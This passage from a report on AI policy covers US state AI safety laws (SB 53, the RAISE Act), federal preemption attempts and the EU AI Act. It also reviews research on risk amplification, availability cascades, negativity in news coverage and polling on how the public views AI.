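SB 53 normally gives companies 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's. The law allows something similar for incident reports, if state officials accept the federal standard. It is harder to say who got the audits removed, because many companies and trade associations were lobbying at once.

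Risk advocates gained something from SB 53. A large developer that ignores its published safety framework now breaks the law, whereas before it would only have broken a promise. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the usually pro-market American Enterprise Institute, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. On the day SB 1047 was vetoed, the groups behind it, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. They had an interest in saying so, but California did pass SB 53, a law on the same subject, within a year.

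### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describe the final terms.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law |
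|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Disasters covered | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
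| Oversight | Existing state agencies | A new office, with compulsory registration |

The ban on releasing dangerous models was the largest loss for risk advocates, because it was the only part of the bill that could have kept a product off the market. But the changes didn't all favour the companies. The final law covers smaller disasters, keeps the short reporting deadline that Anthropic had opposed in California, and has a permanent office to enforce it.

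*紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against New York's AI safety bill for a year, then backed it about a month after Governor Hochul signed it. The article gives no source for the lobbying claim, so it is weak evidence. It also says OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed having similar laws in two large states, which would give them a reason to want New York's law to use California's wording. Hochul was also under federal pressure, because President Trump had ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws about a week before she signed.

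New York opened the registration site for its RAISE Act on 10 November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state attorney general has since created a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a third law of this kind, which also takes effect in 2027.

### The attempts to override state laws

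Leading the Future's backers want preemption. According to Gage, they believe that regulation entrenches big companies and helps China. Their allies in Washington have tried several times to get preemption, and have offered more in return as the attempts failed.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters then failed to add a measure overriding state AI laws to a defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money. The order can't repeal state laws, and California's and New York's are both still law.

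The next attempt came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, whose June 2026 draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks and submit to audits twice a year, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also have made existing federal AI programs permanent law.

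That still wasn't enough for most critics. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would have made companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models, while still overriding state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By early December, neither proposal had become law.

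Over about sixteen months, the offer to opponents had grown from nothing to audits and then to a federal power to stop a model's release. Campaigning was only part of the reason, since AI had also become much more capable and less popular. Veto points had helped the companies in California, but they now helped risk advocates because the companies were the ones asking for a new law.

### Europe's AI Act

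The European Union started earlier and went further. In 2021 the European Commission proposed to regulate AI mainly by its use, with strict duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. The European Parliament and national governments then added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. The Future of Life Institute had urged lawmakers since 2021 to cover such models. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 probably persuaded more of them than the institute had, but the institute's earlier advocacy helped.

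Companies had more influence over what the chapter required. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose models were not in themselves high-risk. The final law, published in July 2024, doesn't treat such models as high-risk by default and gives them separate, mostly lighter duties. In November 2023, after lobbying by European AI companies such as Mistral, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. They failed, but the law exempts many openly available models from some duties.

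Companies did better after the law had passed. In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In mid-2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring, to December 2027, and by 12 months for AI inside regulated products, to August 2028. Banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), though they still have to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot.

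The EU also had a practical reason for the delay. A company that follows the EU's official technical standards can presume it complies with the law, but the bodies writing those standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. Enforcing the rules on time would have left companies guessing what compliance meant, so even a strong supporter of the law might have accepted a delay.

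The amendments also made the law stricter in one respect by extending its bans to AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate deepfakes of people who have not consented, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. These harms have identifiable victims, which may be why the EU added these bans while postponing other rules.

### Whose views reach officials

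The fights over SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were unusual, because many states began by asking a committee to study AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) used these committees' reports to see what policymakers thought was important. It found committees in 31 states and analysed all 18 that had published reports. In each of nine areas, such as health, a report could score up to two points for discussing benefits and up to two for discussing risks.

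Across the 18 reports, government services scored 30 out of a possible 36 for benefits and 21 for risks, while health scored 23 and 17. No report mentioned a risk in agriculture. The committees generally described AI as inevitable and rarely discussed slowing or refusing its adoption. New Jersey's committee wrote that the learning curve was "too steep to allow delay". None of the reports discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, a risk that appears in 48 percent of the research literature used for comparison.

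Some of this difference comes from the committees' assignments and the scoring. Eleven committees had economic growth among their stated aims and ten wanted to use AI in government, so one would expect them to look for benefits. The reports often discussed risks such as bias in general terms, which the scores for each area would miss. The comparison also came from papers chosen because they classify AI risks.

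Migineishvili and colleagues also conclude that industry had disproportionate weight. Their clearest example is New Jersey, where 19 of 35 outside contributors came from industry and only three from civic groups. This count is persuasive for New Jersey, but the researchers give no similar count for the other states. The reports also do not determine what legislatures do. California and Illinois, both among the 18 states, later passed laws about catastrophic risk.

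Federal agencies also hear from companies through written comments, which they often invite before issuing rules or guidance. Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies gain control by swamping regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this by collecting comments on 40 federal requests about AI. The researchers discarded very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, then used a language model to find the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

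A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Individuals cited fewer than businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. So companies did not give the agencies large amounts of evidence, at least in their own comments, although many publicly demand "evidence-based" policy.

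Companies may have had more influence than this suggests, because Tran and colleagues counted citations, not changes to rules, and companies can also lobby officials privately or testify to Congress. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the detailed arguments to them. The filtering also removed more than 8,000 comments from individuals, so the results can't show whether agencies listened to the many people who wrote a paragraph because they were worried.

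### Too much regulation or too little

Some critics think fear of AI has already produced premature rules. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The best available cost figure is a European Commission forecast that compliance will cost between €23,850 and €40,400 for certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). Such costs would burden small companies most, as with the approval of GM crops.

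The forecast leaves out the unseen loss from products that companies never launch because of the rules. Apple and Meta delayed AI features in Europe in 2024, but Apple blamed competition law and Meta blamed privacy regulators. Those delays are evidence that European rules can keep features from users, but not that the AI Act did so.

The opposite complaint is that regulation lags far behind the hazards. Europe's high-risk rules will not fully apply until seven years after the Commission proposed them. Neither California nor New York requires companies to get approval before releasing a model. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, according to 張, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to hold back models that had not passed independent safety tests. New York's fines are small for companies this large. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue,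 the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation is 0.015 percent of that revenue. Europe's highest fine, for prohibited uses of AI, would be 7 percent, or $1.4 billion.

The American laws have probably had modest costs and benefits so far, because they require companies to do what they were already doing. Anthropic told California's legislators in 2024 that its own safety policy was a reasonable burden for any company able to train such large models, and 16 companies had already promised to publish similar policies. The laws therefore change little, except for a company that would have broken its promise.

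People can agree that a law costs little and still disagree about whether it is premature, because its value depends on how likely and how severe a rare disaster would be with and without it. Suppose six companies each spend $10 million a year to comply with a transparency law. To justify that $60 million, the law would have to lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by six percentage points, which is a lot to expect from published safety plans. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, lowering the chance by 0.06 of a percentage point is enough.

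Better evidence may come from incident reports. Starting in 2027, California must publish anonymous summaries of the reports it receives. New York has exempted its reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders will find it harder to learn whether those reports prevented anything.

### What the new Congress can change

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Unfinished bills expire when the old Congress ends, so sponsors of any national AI law will have to start again. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that her party can't wait until the 2028 election to pass one.

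In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published the day after the midterms, Hashim (2026) predicted a stronger bill than the one Trahan had written with Obernolte. He expected mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He thought Congress might even consider strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. He estimated that Democrats could have 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes it usually takes to end debate on a bill.

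They would also need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. By Hashim's figures, an override would require Democrats to win the votes of 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members. Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat might persuade Trump to sign, but admits that nothing about Trump is certain.

Democrats may not agree among themselves either. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different kinds of Democrat won, with little consensus about what to do. Even if they agree that AI needs rules, they could divide over whether federal law should override California's and New York's laws. Without a new federal law, those state laws will stand, and New York's takes effect two days before the new Congress meets.

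## News, campaigns and what the public expects of AI

The new Congress will face a worried public. In late September 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Risk advocates have helped spread this worry, but the evidence that they created it is weak.

### How a warning spreads

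Hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. To explain this, *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares a warning to a signal passing through a series of amplifiers, called "stations", each of which can strengthen or weaken it. The stations include scientists, government agencies, news media, campaign groups and people's friends.

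They proposed that each station handles a warning in seven steps. Suppose a woman hears that a chemical plant near her town has had a small leak.

1. She notices the report, among many others that she ignores.
2. She works out what it means.
3. She judges how dangerous the leak is, probably with a mental shortcut such as recalling a similar accident.
4. She attaches values to it. She may think it unfair, for example, that the owners take the profit while the town takes the risk.
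5. She talks it over with friends and neighbours.
6. She decides whether to put up with the risk or do something about it.
7. She acts on that decision, perhaps by joining a group or by forgetting the whole matter.

Whatever a person tells others about a risk becomes a new signal. Kasperson and colleagues expected a warning to grow when it gets a lot of news coverage, when experts disagree in public, or when reports are dramatic or bring to mind a strong image, such as a mushroom cloud. They doubted that reassuring statements could cancel out frightening ones, even in balanced coverage.

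The reaction then has its own effects, which can reach people far from the original hazard. The radiation from Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, but the accident devastated the plant's owner and brought stricter rules for the whole industry. It may also have made reactors slightly more dangerous for a while, because operators around the world shut them down more often for safety checks, and shutting down and restarting are the riskiest phases of operation. Similarly, Switzerland ordered the burning of 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese that contained harmful bacteria. French cheesemakers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including the French version, then fell by more than a quarter.

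The same stations can also play a hazard down. Kasperson and colleagues named smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as serious risks that got too little attention. Covering both directions makes the framework fair to both sides but hard to test, since it can describe any outcome after the event. Kasperson and colleagues admitted that they did not yet have a full theory, and Kasperson still called it a conceptual framework in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (2012). Nevada's nuclear waste office partly funded the 1988 article. The state was fighting a plan to bury the country's used reactor fuel there, so it had an interest in research on the indirect costs of a feared site.

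Experiments do support one part of the account, that warnings change as people pass them on. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a topic and asked each to write a message for the next person in a chain. The messages became more negative as they travelled, especially on topics that people dread. Showing people the original balanced text again did not correct this.

### Availability cascades

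In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, the critic of the precautionary principle, tried to explain how a whole community can come to believe in a danger. They started from the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The more people talk about a danger, the more easily others recall it, and the more likely it seems. They called this process, when it reinforces itself, an *availability cascade*. It combines two simpler kinds of cascade.

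In an *informational cascade*, people with little knowledge of their own rely on what others seem to believe. This can be sensible for each person and still lead the group to a false conclusion. Suppose a waste dump is harmless, and residents take turns giving their opinions, each with a piece of private evidence that is right 60 percent of the time. If the first two both call the dump dangerous, the third should agree even if her own evidence suggests it is safe, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, so their opinions give the town no new information.

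The first two residents will both be wrong 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both right 36 percent of the time. If they disagree, the next two are in the same position as the first two. The town therefore settles on the wrong answer in 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 31 percent of cases. The arithmetic is the same for a dump that is dangerous, which the town would dismiss as harmless about 31 percent of the time, so this kind of cascade doesn't favour warnings.

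In a *reputational cascade*, people go along with a belief to win approval or avoid criticism. Kuran and Sunstein imagined a resident of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built over buried chemical waste, who at first thinks the press is overreacting. She finds neighbours who agree, but as the story grows, fewer of them are willing to say so, and she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Eventually she joins in, which makes it harder for the remaining sceptics to speak up. Kuran and Sunstein called this loss of dissenting voices an "unavailability cascade".

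Kuran and Sunstein used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start cascades. They included both environmental groups that publicize disasters and companies that publicize huge court awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. They thought most of these people believed their own claims, and that the campaigns often did good by getting the public to face a problem everyone had been ignoring.

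Promoters of technology tend to leave that part out. Marc Andreessen, a major donor to Leading the Future, has called the article the most important he had come across in 20 years (Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*). But investors' enthusiasm about AI could be a cascade too. Investors constantly hear about companies that made fortunes, and an investor who publicly doubts the boom may lose deals and friends.

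Kuran and Sunstein wanted to give civil servants more protection from public demands and to publish reliable risk information in one place. After Sunstein developed his views on fear and regulation, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) replied in *Fear of Democracy* that people who argue about risk are often arguing about how society should be run. Expert calculations of cost and benefit leave that disagreement out. If Kahan and colleagues are right, some apparently mistaken beliefs about AI may be objections to who controls it, and better information would not remove them.

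### Bad news and good publicity

Cascades depend on people having something to talk about, and news organizations have reason to supply bad news. The best evidence comes from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same story on randomly chosen visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests from 2013 to 2015, with about 54,000 headlines and 2.8 million clicks.

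Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These effects are small. The average click rate was 1.39 percent, so a negative word would add about 32 clicks to the usual 1,390 per 100,000 viewers. An editor who chooses among headlines all day will still notice the difference and may learn to write more negative ones.

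The result is weaker evidence that fear attracts readers. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", none of which necessarily refers to a hazard. Robertson and colleagues also found that words linked to sadness increased clicks, while words linked to fear reduced them and words linked to anger had no clear effect. They suggest that people may share frightening stories more readily than they read them, because sharing, unlike reading, is public. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that people do share bad news more in general.

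People also react physically to bad news. Stuart Soroka and colleagues (2019) showed BBC news stories to 1,156 people in 17 countries and measured their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with arousal. On average, participants reacted more strongly to negative stories. But the difference was not statistically significant in every country, and individuals varied a great deal, according to the Institute for Social Research's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*. The researchers concluded that good news has a large audience too.

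Bad news can upset people without making them more cautious. *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion* reports an experiment with 229 people. Those who watched a negative news video felt much worse afterwards, and their average score for negative feelings rose from 13.4 to 18.9. Those who watched a neutral video showed no change. The negative video did not make people less willing to take risks. However, such experiments usually involve choices about money, so bad news might still make people more wary of the particular thing it covers.

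Editors have long put crime and violence first, according to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a review of research, but for much of the history of biotechnology and AI, news coverage of these technologies was mostly positive. *Biotechnology and the American Media* (Nisbet and Lewenstein, 2002) studied biotechnology coverage in the New York Times and Newsweek from 1970 to 1999 and found it overwhelmingly positive, with an emphasis on scientific progress and economic prospects. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) examined 30 years of New York Times articles and found that those about AI were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of it had grown.

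Companies supplied much of this good news. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen looked at 760 articles about AI in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, about twice as many as from universities. A reporter on deadline can write up a product launch in an hour but may need weeks to find out whether the product works.

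ChatGPT changed news coverage of AI. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, whose experiments are described below, cite a study of British headlines from 2023 as evidence that alarming stories about AI were often about threats to humanity's existence. The public had therefore heard several decades of mostly cheerful news about AI before it heard much about extinction. If press coverage alone determined opinion, Americans should have started out enthusiastic about AI.

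### What people say about AI

Americans were pessimistic about AI in polls from autumn 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in which 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Among all adults, 27 percent thought the pace was about right. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data cites that poll in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), which compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each.

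Those answers don't mean that most Americans want to stop AI. About half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation, though about eight in ten said the same of protecting workers and of keeping AI under human control. The poll took place less than two weeks after the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, so respondents may have been unusually anxious. And when a question about human survival offers "somewhat concerned" as an answer, many people who seldom think about the subject will choose it.

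Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

The people who build AI expect much more of it than the public does. In August 2026, Anthropic polled its own staff and American adults for *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. The two groups mostly agreed about what AI could already do, so the public doesn't expect less simply because it is behind on the news. Staff know more about what is coming, but people who expect little of AI are also unlikely to take a job at Anthropic.

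Polls that ask about one thing at a time don't reveal what people would give up. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose between imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. In December 2025 they showed nine pairs of proposals to 14,239 people in seven countries. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation. The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. The researchers assigned these features at random so they could measure how each one affected people's choices.

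Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. This gap understates the preference because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of the pairs. In pairs where the aims differed, the overall 12-point gap implies that people chose safety about 61 percent of the time and innovation about 39 percent.

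The preference for safety was substantially stronger among respondents who had said before the experiment that they saw AI more as a risk than as an opportunity. It was also stronger among people who thought the consequences of AI were unpredictable or expected to be worse off personally. But Lundgren and Tallberg measured these beliefs and did not assign them at random, so the experiment doesn't show that making someone worry about AI would change which rules they want. For example, a person who distrusts technology companies might both see more risk and want safety rules, without the first causing the second.

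Two other results suggest that public caution is not a panic among people who know little about AI. People who could answer three factual questions about AI supported regulation more than others did, although the questions were easy. Left-right ideology also had little to do with which proposals people chose. But in an earlier German survey, from 2023, support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025, *Understanding support for AI regulation*).

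The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among professionals and managers with high incomes and a good education than among people with none of those advantages. Legislators, executives and journalists mostly belong to the first group, so they may underestimate how cautious everyone else is.

### Did campaigners cause the worry?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested whether warnings about AI change people's minds. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about either present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

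In two of the experiments, the headlines about catastrophe slightly raised people's belief that AI could cause one, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. That is roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which was too small to be statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The headlines did not consistently make people care less about present harms, an effect many critics of the extinction debate had feared.

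Regardless of what they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to. They were most concerned about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs. If groups that warn about extinction had shaped public opinion, extinction would probably rank higher among these concerns.

Seeing five headlines in one day is a poor approximation of following the news for three years. Repetition could make the effect larger, or people could get used to the warnings or forget them by the following week. The participants also couldn't hear a reply or talk to friends, which is how social amplification is supposed to happen. The experiments show that warnings can change opinion, but suggest that a single warning won't change it much.

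Polls offer rough evidence that advocacy is not the main cause of public worry about AI. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether they feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. ChatGPT's first months and the statement on extinction by AI company leaders and scientists both fell in that period, so either could have caused the rise. But the share then stayed almost level, at 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025, while campaigners founded new groups and fought for laws such as SB 1047. If advocacy were the main cause, the share should have kept rising.

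Personal experience with AI did not remove the public's worry about it. Pew found that the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while concern about AI hardly changed. People who like a chatbot at work may still dislike what they think the technology will do to their children's schools or their own pay.

China provides another test, because independent campaign groups have little freedom there. Of the seven countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, it had the highest average support for regulating AI, at 5.59 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.40 in the United States. Chinese respondents rated all the proposals highly, so the exact order of countries means little. But people evidently don't need local campaign groups to want AI regulated. Campaigners may have more influence over priorities, since the preference for safety over innovation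 was weak in China and strong in Britain, Germany and the United States. That difference may instead arise because people in a fast-growing economy care more about growth.

Many Americans also have reasons to worry that don't depend on any campaign. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night, and that his main concern was losing his job. Electricity bills are another reason. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, attributed to data centers $9.3 billion of what customers pay to keep power plants available in 2025–26.

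A campaign can still affect whom people blame for higher electricity bills. A household sees that its bill has gone up but not whether the cause is fuel prices, storms, new power lines or something else. Risk advocates connected the bills to a particular building and a particular company, and gave people something to sign. They have probably achieved more by turning existing complaints into demands than by persuading contented people to be afraid. The super PACs' advertising in 2026 probably did little of either, since most of it never mentioned AI.

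### Promises that frighten people

Companies have spread some of the alarm themselves. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned in an interview with Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Companies that sell AI to employers by promising to cut labour costs are making much the same prediction, and workers can see those advertisements too.

Exaggerated promises cause a different problem, because people remember who made them. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. People could reasonably put one missed date down to bad luck, but they should trust the speaker less after several in a row.

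Suppose you think there is an 80 percent chance that a company makes honest forecasts, and that honest forecasters are right 70 percent of the time and boastful ones 30 percent. After one failed forecast, the chance that the company is honest falls to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63 percent. After three, it is 24 percent. You would then have good reason to doubt the company's next statement, even if it were a true one about safety.

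Failed warnings damage a campaigner's reputation too, but usually more slowly. A promise tends to come with a date, since investors and customers want to know when the product will be ready. A warning that a reactor might melt down has no date, and the reactor can run safely for forty years without proving it wrong. If a warning does have a date and the disaster hasn't happened by then, campaigners can say they prevented it, which is sometimes true.

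The promises about AI are easier to check than most. If AI makes discoveries worth a Nobel Prize by 2030, the companies will have earned some of the trust the public now withholds. But people who come to believe the companies about AI's power will also have more reason to believe them about its dangers, so success may not make the public less worried.
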